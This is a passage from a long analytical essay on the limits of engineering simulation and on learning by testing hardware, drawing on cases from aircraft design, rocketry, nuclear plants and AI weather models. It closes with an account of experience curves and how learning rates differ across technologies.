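The codes were useful throughout, but mainly because physicists kept correcting them with new shots. *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) calls them critical to reaching ignition but "not yet truly predictive". Peak fusion output still comes 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than the simulations predict. To get the timing right, physicists multiply the energy reaching the capsule by a factor taken from experiments. Several explanations for the discrepancy were consistent with the equations, so the experimenters fired at a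 series of small targets, adding one complication at a time. This ruled out one explanation, the mixing of gas or capsule material with the can's gold wall.

### Wings in wind tunnels

Aircraft designers get feedback that weapons designers no longer have, since every wing they approve eventually flies. They have also replaced much of their testing with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flow. A Boeing chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) shows that the number of wings the company tested in wind tunnels for each new airliner fell from 77 for the 767, around 1980, to 11 for the 787. Boeing's other counts differ. Boeing (2003) put the 767's total at more than 50, and Boeing (2004) said it had tested as many as 60 designs in the past and would test fewer than a dozen for the 787. The reduction is therefore somewhere between fourfold and sevenfold.

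These figures count designs and don't measure how long each one spent in the tunnel. The company that published them was also promoting a new aircraft. Ball's presentation lists wind tunnels in nine cities and describes the 787's test programme as extensive. CFD let Boeing discard poor wing designs before building models of them. This worked because a new airliner's wing in cruise is not very different from earlier wings that Boeing had measured both in tunnels and in flight.

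Wind tunnels also have limits. Boeing tested models of the 777 at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million, but the aircraft cruises at 40 to 50 million, so its engineers had to extrapolate from both tunnel and computer results.

### Breaking real wings

Before an airliner enters service, its maker bends the wings of a complete airframe with hydraulic jacks to test whether the structure can withstand 150 per cent of the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 the 777's wings broke at 154 per cent. In 2006 the Airbus A380's wing broke at about 145 per cent, and Airbus had to strengthen it slightly. Both results are within about 3 per cent of the target, which is very good for such a complicated structure, but Airbus had calculated that the A380's wing would pass.

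Some errors have been much larger. The wing of the C-17, an American military transport, failed at 128 per cent in 1992, and investigators blamed a calculation error (a verification problem) and optimistic assumptions (a validation problem). In 2009 Boeing found in a test that stresses where the 787's wing joins its body were higher than its models had predicted, and it had to postpone the first flight to reinforce the joint. The 787 was the company's first airliner with a mainly composite structure, so Boeing had less experience to check those models against than it had for aluminium.

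American regulations make the same distinction, allowing a manufacturer to rely on structural analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure.

### Certification by analysis

Certification by analysis means using simulation in place of some of the tests that regulators require. In the presentation, Ball described certification by simulation as the goal for "tomorrow" and asked when that would be. Eighteen years later, the method reduces testing in some areas but has not replaced it.

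Flight near the stall is among the hardest conditions to simulate. A wing's maximum lift determines how slowly an aircraft can safely take off and land, and it depends on eddies that ordinary CFD only approximates. NASA (2022) set a goal of predicting maximum lift as accurately as a certification flight test can measure it. The aerospace journalist Keith Button argues for such work by citing the crash of a Gulfstream G650 in April 2011, which killed all four people aboard during a test flight. The crew were practising a take-off with one engine at idle, and near the ground the wing stalled at a shallower angle than the company's engineers had estimated. Better analysis might have saved the crew, but the accident also came from relying on an estimate outside the conditions in which anyone had checked it.

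Progress since then has mostly consisted of comparing simulations with tests already done. The recommended practice in AIAA (2021) sets out six tasks for a manufacturer that wants to use modelling to reduce flight testing. Japan's space agency, JAXA, is comparing simulated stability with flight-test data to write guidelines, according to its *Research and Development on Aircraft Certification DX(Flyability)* (2025). DLR, the German aerospace centre, tried certification by analysis on the Airbus A320's flaps, and its simulations agreed with the existing tests. "At the beginning, you have to test more to gain trust," DLR's Fischer told the journalist Thierry Dubois. EASA, the European aviation regulator, agrees that analysis can save time and money on composite structures, but it still treats the amount of testing needed for new structures similar to old ones as an open question.

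### The San Onofre steam generators

In a nuclear power station's steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils the water around them. In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed new steam generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in its two reactors at San Onofre. On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak after less than a year of use. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that tubes had vibrated so hard in their U-shaped bends that they wore each other away.

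The NRC inspectors reported that Edison traced the vibration to fluid-elastic instability. A tube in a stream of steam and water normally shakes a little, and friction damps the movement. Above a critical flow speed, the moving tube takes energy from the flow faster than friction can remove it, and the vibration grows. Mitsubishi had calculated the flow with its own code, FIT-III. The inspectors' calculations with another code gave speeds three to four times higher. If the real speed is 3.5 times the calculated one, a tube calculated to be at 40 per cent of the critical speed is actually at 140 per cent, and its vibration will grow.

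The NRC (2013) found that, before the generators were built, Edison's staff questioned the results of the FIT-III code on numerous occasions but then accepted the design, and that Mitsubishi did not rigorously follow up all of its own consultants' concerns. In a separate inspection, the NRC faulted how Mitsubishi's design section passed results to the researchers who analysed vibration. Another code that gave higher speeds already existed, so a more careful designer could have found much of the error without building anything.

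Designers also normally guarded against tubes swinging sideways, out of the plane of the U, by putting bars between them. At San Onofre the tubes moved within that plane, where the bars did little to hold them. The NRC said this type of wear had not been seen before in steam generators of this kind. Even with perfect flow speeds, a designer might have checked them only against the limit for sideways motion. Edison closed both reactors permanently in 2013. The industry then ran a test programme on in-plane vibration, and its steam generator group, SGMP, reported in 2020 that no generator operating in the United States was considered susceptible.

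### Simulators that learn from data

A learned simulator, or surrogate, is a machine-learning model trained on many examples of inputs and outcomes to predict the outcome for a new input without solving the equations. It is much faster than a conventional simulation. *Faster by Design* (2026), from IBM and the racing-car maker Dallara, says that one detailed flow simulation of a car typically takes thousands of processor-core hours, and reports a surrogate accurate enough for the early stages of design. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* that surrogates make predictions in milliseconds to seconds.

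Nerrise and colleagues also trained five surrogates on simulations of one family of saloon cars and tested them on four other collections of vehicle shapes. One surrogate's error in surface pressure was 0.042 on the saloon family and 1.02 on a broader set of road cars. The error is measured relative to the size of the pressures, so a model that predicted zero everywhere would score exactly 1. Across all five surrogates and the four other collections, the error ranged from 0.58 to 2.04.

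Further training on ten new simulations corrected most of this. The surrogate's error on the new cars fell to about 0.20, but its error on the original family rose to 0.35. A fresh model trained only on the same ten simulations did nearly as well on the new cars, with an error of 0.215. Across 40 such comparisons, the surrogate with earlier training was more accurate in only 17. The test was harsh because the two collections differed in flow solver and turbulence treatment as well as body shape, so part of the measured error is disagreement between the simulations. A surrogate of this kind is also limited because it learns to reproduce a flow solver and cannot detect where the solver is wrong.

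Weather models offer a better test of extrapolation because they learn from reconstructions of the real atmosphere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet without any samples containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as the model trained on all the data. For the Category 5 storms, it forecast central pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real ones fell below 970, and its output gave no sign that these forecasts were unreliable. Its training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but those storms work by a different mechanism. When the researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from only one ocean,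 the model did much better there because it could learn from similar storms elsewhere.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reports a more general problem. The study examined places and months in which 2020 broke the local record for heat, cold or wind. On these records, the leading European physics model beat three AI models at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors grew steadily with the margin over the old record. The researchers concluded that the AI models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation.

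Six months later, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) objected in *Beyond the record* that those AI models give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 °C and 44 °C are equally likely, the best such forecast is 40 °C, which is 4 degrees too low whenever the heat record falls, even if the model represents the heatwave perfectly. They tested four newer AI systems that produce a range of forecasts, using records broken in 2022. Two days ahead, all four beat the European physics-based system on both heat and cold. Their errors on heat were 18 to 34 per cent lower by a score that also counts false alarms, and their advantage on heat was larger for the most extreme records. Results for wind were mixed, with one of the four doing worse than the physics system throughout.

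Much of the improvement on extreme heat came from fewer false alarms, since the physics system had forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times too often. Only 28 such records occurred in the data, too few to be strong evidence of skill in forecasting them. Some rankings could also reverse if the forecasts were checked against a different dataset. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found the same advantage on record heat when forecasts were compared with weather station measurements, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that AI systems improved several aspects of tropical cyclone forecasts. The results for newer systems largely refute the claim that AI models fail whenever a local record is broken, at least for heat.

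A local record is fairly mild extrapolation, though. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a temperature new to one place may resemble conditions the model has seen in another, just as FourCastNet could learn about Atlantic storms from Pacific ones. FourCastNet failed a harder test, in which all strong storms were removed from its training data.

Weather models also have far more data to learn from than a model of a pioneer plant would. Reconstructions of the atmosphere at six-hour intervals from 1979 to 2017 give about 57,000 global snapshots, and forecasters find out within days whether each new forecast was right. A pioneer plant has no full-size record of its own, so a surrogate model would have to learn from smaller equipment, other plants or a conventional simulation. If it learned from a simulation, it would copy the simulation's mistakes, as the models that rank drug crystals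 do.

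## Rapid iteration with real hardware

A designer without a trustworthy simulation can learn from real hardware if it is cheap enough to lose. Hardware-rich iteration means building many prototypes, fitting them with sensors, running them until something breaks, and correcting the next one, which is often already under construction. The alternative is to spend years on analysis and on tests of parts, then build one expensive unit that has to work. If hardware-rich iteration suits new industry in general, it could speed up the slow build-test cycles in the argument about superintelligence, but most of the evidence comes from rockets.

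### When it pays to break things

A failed test destroys a unit and may damage its surroundings. It also takes time, during which the company keeps paying its engineers. In return, it reveals faults. The cost of finding one fault by testing is therefore

(*U* + *D* + *m* × *T*) ÷ *k*

where *U* is the cost of the unit, *D* is the damage the failure does to everything else, *T* is the length of a cycle in months, *m* is the monthly cost of the team and its equipment, and *k* is the average number of faults that a test reveals. Testing pays if this comes to less than the cost of finding the fault by analysis. The figures below are invented, and the costs are in millions of dollars.

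| | Engine on a test stand | Prototype rocket | Full-size plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit or replacement parts (*U*) | 2 | 60 | 100 |
| Other damage (*D*) | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Monthly cost (*m*) | 8 | 30 | 15 |
| Months per cycle (*T*) | 0.25 | 3 | 18 |
| Faults revealed per test (*k*) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost per fault | 10 | 80 | 210 |
| Months to find ten faults | 5 | 15 | 90 |

If analysis costs $100 million per fault, the engine and rocket builders should test and the plant builder should calculate. Time accounts for $270 million of the plant's $420 million cost per cycle. Halving the cycle's length would save the plant's owner more than free replacement parts would.

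However, the cost of finding a fault by analysis varies. The first faults are cheap to find on paper, as Kemper's undersized nitrogen plant would have been, but later ones cost more, and some cannot be found on paper at all. A sensible builder calculates until the next fault would be cheaper to find by testing. The value of *k* also varies, because an early failure hides later ones. If a rocket explodes on the launch pad, for example, engineers learn nothing about its heat shield.

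### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. In June 1962, combustion instability destroyed an F-1 on a test stand. In this kind of instability, a pressure wave moves back and forth across the combustion chamber, the propellants burn faster where the pressure is high, and the extra burning strengthens the wave. The wave can wreck an engine in a fraction of a second.

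A small model would have been a poor guide, because the waves and the burning can reinforce each other in a large engine but not in a small one. The frequency of the waves rises as the chamber gets narrower, but a fuel droplet of a given size takes about the same time to burn in any chamber.

*U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, a history of American rocket engines, describes a two-year effort to fix the problem. Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, ran 2,000 tests on 210 designs of the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber. The designs combined 14 injector configurations with 15 arrangements of baffles, metal dividers on the injector's face that break up the waves. Fast pressure sensors showed which waves dominated.

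Eventually one combination ran without going unstable, but this was only limited evidence of a stable design, because instability starts by chance. If 1 per cent of firings went unstable, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of 50 stable tests in a row. Rocketdyne therefore set off a small bomb inside the engine soon after it reached full thrust, and checked that the engine recovered. The bomb removed the wait for a rare event, as a seed crystal does in a drug factory. According to Moon Daily, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs between 1967 and 1973 without any instability. If each engine had had a 1 per cent risk of instability, there would have been a 48 per cent chance of at least one case.

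The engineers cured the fault without a theory that could predict it. Two decades after the last Saturn V flight, Oefelein and Yang (1993) wrote in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* that understanding and predicting such instabilities "continues to pose significant challenges". This supports the claim that some behaviour could not be calculated, at least by human designers of that period. But the F-1 also shows that trial and error need not be slow when one part causes the trouble and a test takes seconds.

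### Falcon 1

SpaceX, the American rocket company, lost its first three rockets. Each was a Falcon 1, a small vehicle for light satellites.

- In March 2006 a corroded nut on a fuel line leaked, and the fire shut the engine down about half a minute after launch.
- In March 2007 propellant sloshing in the second stage sent it out of control before it reached orbit.
- In August 2008 the first stage, which was still pushing slightly after its engine shut down, bumped into the second stage just after they separated.

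SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation and reached orbit on 28 September 2008, eight weeks after the third failure.

A better-informed designer could probably have avoided the first two failures, since engineers had long known about corrosion in sea air and sloshing propellant. The third was harder to catch because the engine's leftover thrust after shutdown barely registered in SpaceX's ground tests, where the pressure remaining in the chamber was lower than that of the surrounding air. In the near-vacuum where the stages separate, that thrust was enough to make them collide.

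SpaceX was almost out of money by Falcon 1's fourth launch. If that launch had failed too, people would probably cite SpaceX as a rocket company that should have done more analysis. Companies that run out of money after their third failure rarely become case studies, so the famous examples make rapid iteration with real hardware look safer than it is.

### Starship

Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, has a booster and an upper stage called the ship. The company wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them. It tested the ship alone first, and lost four prototypes during or just after landing attempts between December 2020 and March 2021. The next one landed safely that May. The table lists every flight of the complete rocket up to early December 2026.

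| Flight | Date | Booster | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | Lost before the stages separated | Lost with the booster |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | Lost after separation | Lost during the climb |
| 3 | 14 March 2024 | Lost just above the sea | Lost during re-entry |
| 4 | 6 June 2024 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 5 | 13 October 2024 | Caught by the tower | Controlled splashdown |
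| 6 | 19 November 2024 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | Caught by the tower | Lost during the climb |
| 8 | 6 March 2025 | Caught by the tower | Lost during the climb |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | Lost before splashdown | Lost during re-entry |
| 10 | 26 August 2025 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
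| 12 | 22 May 2026 | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | Hit the sea at high speed | Controlled splashdown |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | Controlled splashdown | First orbit, controlled splashdown |
| 15 | 13 November 2026 | Controlled splashdown | Orbit, caught by the tower |

On both orbital flights the ship released 26 working satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX has still not caught both stages on one flight. *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) reports that the booster's guidance system diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico on Flight 15, and that SpaceX has yet to refuel a Starship in orbit, which its planned Moon landings require.

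Progress was uneven. The ship came down under control on Flights 4, 5 and 6. Then SpaceX introduced a second version with many changes at once and lost three in a row. The boosters also did worse at first when a third version appeared in 2026. The simple model above leaves this out because it assumes that fixing faults creates no new ones. The plants RAND studied had similar trouble when owners introduced several new steps together.

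SpaceX also flew less often than it had hoped. In November 2024 a manager said there might be as many as 25 flights in 2025, but there were five. The average gap between flights across the programme has been about three months. The second flight came seven months after the first, which wrecked its launch pad. Regulators can lengthen the cycle too. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration cleared SpaceX to fly again after closing its investigation of Flight 12.

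The programme was also expensive. SpaceX told regulators in May 2026 that it had spent more than $15 billion on Starship, including about $3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). The 2025 spending comes to about $600 million for each of that year's five flights, nearly four times the figure for the hypothetical rocket above. Much of that money paid for factories, launch pads and later vehicles, so each test cost less than this, but outsiders cannot tell how much less.

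### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) worked on its first flight, on 16 November 2022, when it launched an uncrewed Orion capsule that travelled past the Moon and back. It carried astronauts on its second flight, in April 2026, whereas Starship has never carried anyone.

NASA's auditors found that SLS had cost $23.8 billion since 2012, that its first flight was six years late, and that the booster and engine contracts had overrun by $6 billion, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*. Scott, an official in the auditors' office, told Congress that each of the first four missions would cost at least $4.2 billion, including Orion and ground equipment but excluding $42 billion of development. NASA could hardly have planned to lose several rockets at that price, so it had to do the analysis first.

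SLS succeeded only partly because of analysis. Its main engines came from the Space Shuttle, and its boosters were longer versions of the Shuttle's, so engineers could check their calculations against records from 135 flights. SLS's task was also easier than Starship's because NASA throws the rocket away after each launch.

Even so, Orion's heat shield unexpectedly lost chunks of charred material on the first flight. New Space Economy reports that NASA needed more than 100 further tests in jets of superheated gas to understand the damage. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. Earlier ground tests had missed this because of the usual weakness of accelerated testing. They heated the samples faster than the flight did, which left the char porous enough for the gas to escape.

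### Process plants

A whole process plant costs too much and takes too long to build to be a disposable prototype. If one performs poorly, the owner repairs it, so each cycle means a shutdown, some rebuilding and another start-up. Raízen needed about five years of these cycles at Piracicaba.

Many rocket faults also appear quickly. A Starship flight lasts between a few minutes and a day, and a fault that destroys the vehicle appears within that time. No series of short runs would have exposed the slow damage to the heat exchanger at Anacortes. Keeping people away from a failure is also harder at a plant. SpaceX can clear the sea and air below a rocket's path, but a plant needs operators and maintenance crews, and it may have neighbours.

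The method transfers much better to single process steps. Bosch's work on the ammonia converters was hardware-rich iteration. Numbering up extends the method further because the small unit tested is the one the commercial plant will use.

Testing steps one at a time cannot expose faults that arise between them, such as Kemper's trouble with coarse ash. A company can find these faults by iteration only if it tests the whole chain of steps, at a size close enough to the final plant for the same faults to appear.

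### The reactor pilot programme

Small nuclear reactors seem better suited to this approach than large plants, because a factory could build many copies of one design. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to authorize three advanced reactors, with the goal that each reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects for its new Reactor Pilot Program. It authorized the test reactors itself, so the developers did not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first.

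Four companies met the date:

- Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory, was the first, in June 2026.
- Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed later that month. The US Air Force had flown the reactor to Utah, as a photograph in World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) records.
- Deployable Energy's Unity went critical in Idaho on 30 June, which met the president's target of three. The Department of Energy (2026) ran this test under a follow-on scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.
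- Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X went critical early on 4 July, according to the Department of Energy.

Three of the four therefore came from the pilot programme, which had 11 projects. It took about 13 months to go from a presidential order to working test reactors, which is fast for the nuclear industry. This shows that small, low-risk reactors need not take many years to approve and build.

All four were zero-power tests, in which the reactor makes almost no heat. Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, calls Aalo's machine a "Critical Test Reactor". Such a test checks the developer's calculations of how neutrons move through the fuel and shows that the company can obtain fuel, assemble a core and control it. These are real achievements, but the neutron physics was already among the best-understood parts of a reactor. Enrico Fermi's team made a pile of uranium and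 graphite go critical in Chicago in 1942, at about half a watt, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up 15 years later.

A commercial reactor has to remove a lot of heat from its fuel for years. One that makes 30 megawatts of heat, enough for about 10 megawatts of electricity, splits about 30 grams of uranium a day. A zero-power test running at one watt would take about 80,000 years to split that much, so it reveals almost nothing about how fuel swells and cracks with use, whether the coolant corrodes the pipes, or whether flowing coolant makes tubes vibrate, as it did at San Onofre. It also does not show what the electricity will cost.

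The programme is also only the start of hardware-rich iteration. So far, several companies with different designs have each produced one test reactor. To iterate, each company must run its reactor at power, find what goes wrong and build a corrected version.

The United States once developed reactors in roughly this way. Since the early 1950s, engineers have run more than 50 reactors at the Idaho site, in a thinly populated desert. In 1954 they deliberately destroyed one, BORAX-I, to learn how it would behave in an accident. The remote location helped protect the public, but it did not protect the operators. In January 1961 a small army reactor there, SL-1, exploded when a worker pulled a control rod out too far, killing all three men on duty.

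Testing small reactors that can safely be destroyed would speed up the search for faults that appear within hours or months, but not for faults that develop slowly, like the cracks in the French cooling pipes.

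## Experience curves and the spread of learning rates

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to the total number of units ever made. It can show whether a company that corrects the faults in its first reactor also builds its second for less. The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described such a curve in 1936, after finding that the unit cost of a given aeroplane fell steadily as a factory made more of them.

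### Wright's law

Wright's law says that

cost of unit *x* = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*b*)

Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), whether output goes from 1 unit to 2 or from 1 million to 2 million. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

If the learning rate is 20 per cent, 2^(−*b*) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings the factory has made 1,024 units, and the last one costs 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of what the first did. The table shows the cost of later units as a share of the first unit's.

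| Learning rate | *b* | 8th unit | 32nd unit | 1,024th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 34% | 17% | 3% |

A solar factory can go through many doublings of cumulative output in a few years because it makes a huge number of small, identical units. An industry that has built eight chemical plants has had three doublings, and the next three will take 56 more plants. Analysts usually count installed capacity instead of the number of plants, but the arithmetic is the same.

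### How much the rates vary

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compiles cost and production records for 62 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates *b* for 51 products, taking most of its data from the Nagy group's database. *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) fits curves to seven technologies for power stations and similar plants. The table's unit-cost rates come from the Lafond group's estimates of *b*, and its capital-cost rates come from the Rubin group.

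| Technology | Learning rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | Unit cost or price |
| Ammonia | 40% | Unit cost or price |
| Plants making hydrogen from natural gas | 27% | Capital cost |
| Solar modules | 23% | Unit cost or price |
| Plants that liquefy natural gas | 14% | Capital cost |
| Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from flue gas | 12% | Capital cost |
| Equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from flue gas | 11% | Capital cost |
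| Polystyrene | 11% | Unit cost or price |
| Gas turbine power stations with a steam turbine | 10% | Capital cost |
| Oxygen plants | 10% | Capital cost |
| Wind turbines | 5% | Unit cost or price |
| Coal boilers | 5% | Capital cost |

These differences compound, so ten doublings of cumulative production would leave a transistor at 0.3 per cent of its starting cost and a wind turbine at 61 per cent.

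A high learning rate does not always mean fast progress. By Lafond's estimates, milk has a learning rate of 83 per cent, nearly twice the transistor's. Milk production became only about 2 per cent more efficient each year, but farmers had already produced so much milk that the cumulative total grew by about 0.7 per cent a year, a pace at which it takes a century to double. Transistor makers doubled their cumulative output about every 14 months. Nobody recorded how much milk farmers had produced before the data began, so the researchers estimated it from the growth rate. For slow-growing products, this method pushes the learning rate up, so the rates for some of the chemicals are probably too high as well.

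The sample is also biased towards success. The researchers started from technologies that had shown a significant rate of improvement, and the database came from experience curves that someone had thought worth publishing. A technology whose cost had stayed flat for thirty years was unlikely to be included. Such a sample can also miss rising costs like those reported for nuclear fission. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of fusion costs, cites learning rates of 2 to 15 per cent for fission plants, but also cites reports that costs rose as utilities built more of them.

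A technology that does not exist yet has no measured learning rate, so the same study takes its range for fusion plants, 8 to 20 per cent, from a survey of experts. At those rates, the 32nd fusion plant would cost between about a third and two-thirds as much as the first, whose cost is unknown.

Many of the records contain prices rather than costs, because companies seldom publish their costs. Batteries show how misleading prices can be over short periods. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that the average pack price fell 8 per cent in a year, and attributes the fall to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a shift to a cheaper chemistry. Packs for stationary storage fell 45 per cent, to $70 per kilowatt-hour, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a 45 per cent fall would require cumulative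 production to grow more than sixfold in one year, so experience can hardly explain more than a small part of it. Changes in profit margins matter less over longer periods, and the 93 per cent fall in pack prices since 2010 is far too large for a price war to explain.

### Why costs often rise first

Smooth curves usually leave out the first few plants, which matter most for a pioneer. The best-studied case is flue-gas desulphurization, which removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust. In *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) adjusted a series of cost studies to a standard plant so that they could compare equipment that did the same job in different years. The standard plant had a capacity of 500 megawatts, burned coal with 3.5 per cent sulphur and removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.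 From 1976 onwards, the capital cost fell by 11 per cent with each doubling of worldwide capacity.

When the 2007 study included cost estimates from the first years of commercial use, the cost rose before it fell. The same happened with nitrogen oxide equipment, gas turbine plants and natural gas liquefaction, so costs rose early for at least four of the seven technologies. The study had no information on the other three. Rubin and colleagues attributed the increases mainly to early designs that performed badly and broke down. Running costs for both types of flue-gas equipment also rose significantly.

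A rise in capital cost can be a sign of progress. Suppose a first plant costs $100 million and is designed to make 100 units a day, but makes only 60. The next owner adds spare pumps and better alloys, spends $130 million on the same design capacity and gets 90 units a day. Capital cost per unit of design capacity has risen by 30 per cent, but capital cost per unit of actual daily output has fallen by 13 per cent, from $1.67 million to $1.44 million. Experience curves based on design capacity will make the second plant look worse than the first.

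Some of the apparent rise also comes from starting the curve with an estimate. The early figures for nitrogen oxide equipment came from studies done before commercial use, and RAND had found that such estimates are usually too low. If the next point is the cost of a real plant, the cost will seem to jump even if nothing has become more expensive.

Costs later fell because of a better understanding of the chemistry, more resistant materials and simpler absorbers (the vessels where the gas meets the limestone). Rubin and colleagues trace many of these improvements to sustained research programmes. From 1979, US rules also in effect required desulphurization on every new coal-fired plant, so utilities kept buying the equipment while it was expensive and unreliable. The cellulosic ethanol plants of the 2010s had weaker support, and most of their owners gave up before costs peaked.

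Rubin's 2007 study used this history to forecast the cost of power stations that capture their carbon dioxide, which nobody had yet built at full scale. It found no reliable way to predict the size of an early cost increase, so it assumed that the cost would return to the paper estimate only after the industry had built a certain capacity: 3 gigawatts for gas plants, 5 for ordinary coal plants, 7 for coal gasification and 10 for plants that burn coal in oxygen. Seven gigawatts is about a dozen plants the size of Kemper County. These thresholds are judgements, but they give an idea of how many plants a cautious analyst expected the industry to build before costs fell to the first estimate.

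Even after that point, the study projected learning rates of only 2 to 5 per cent for the capital cost of a whole capture plant, although every part it expected to improve had a rate of at least 5 per cent. Most of the parts were already old. The study assumed that the world had 240 gigawatts of experience with gas turbine plants, so another 100 gigawatts would be only half a doubling. At a learning rate of 10 per cent, that would cut the cost of the turbine section by about 5 per cent. The same 100 gigawatts would take capture equipment from 10 to 110 gigawatts, nearly three and a half doublings, and cut its cost by a third. The turbine section makes up 72 per cent of the capital cost of a gas plant with capture, so the total cost falls slowly.

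### Why rates differ

John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) derives the experience curve from random search. For example, a factory might try one new method at a time and keep it only if it is cheaper than the old one, with each method's cost a random number between 0 and 1. Half of all new methods will beat a current cost of 0.5, but only one in ten will beat 0.1. A successful method halves the cost on average, whatever the current cost, so the gains stay proportionally the same but take longer and longer to find. The average cost after *t* trials is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*), so for large *t* each doubling of the number of trials roughly halves the cost.

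That is a learning rate of 50 per cent, which is higher than almost anything in the table. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, attribute the difference to links between components. In their model, changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it, and the factory keeps the change only if the whole cluster becomes cheaper. Suppose three components are linked and each costs 0.1. A change gives all three new random costs, and the chance that these total less than 0.3 is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 220. A single unlinked component at the same cost has a 1 in 10 chance of improving.

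Over the long run, the model gives

*b* = 1 ÷ (*γ* × *d*)

where *d* is the number of components that change together and *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. With *γ* equal to 1, the learning rate is 50 per cent if *d* is 1, 21 per cent if *d* is 3, and 7 per cent if *d* is 10. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, though a design with more of them takes longer to reach it. If the links are uneven, the component that is hardest to improve sets the pace, and the cost falls in occasional large steps instead of steadily.

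This persuasively explains why a solar module gets cheaper faster than a plant like Kemper, where operators had to adjust the coal, the air and the turbine together. It also suggests practical remedies, such as putting storage between two steps or milling crop waste at a separate depot, so that engineers can improve one step without disturbing the next.

The model assumes that a factory can reject a bad change at no cost and try again, whereas a real plant owner who installs a bad change has paid for it and may lose a year's output. Costs in the model never go up, so it cannot produce the early rise that Rubin's group found. It also counts attempts at improvement, not units made, and gives Wright's law only if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production, which is doubtful for a chemical plant that runs for thirty years.

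Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt add a second cause in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), which sorts 12 low-carbon technologies by design complexity and by how much each installation has to be customized for its site or user. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, they reason that complex technologies are slow to refine because they are extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. Customization slows learning because the next customer wants something slightly different. The same model of solar module can go on a roof in Spain or in a field in Texas, but Kemper's dryers and gasifiers had to suit the local lignite.

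The scheme fits the record well, but the fit may be partly circular. Malhotra and Schmidt say that researchers still need a systematic and repeatable way to measure both properties. Without one, researchers might call a technology complex because its cost has not fallen.

*Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) cites research showing that global cost trends strongly influence what a country pays for solar power but have much less influence on what it pays for wind. If so, a country has to do more of its own learning with wind than with solar. The paper uses projections in which wind levels off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to between $3 and $15 by 2050.

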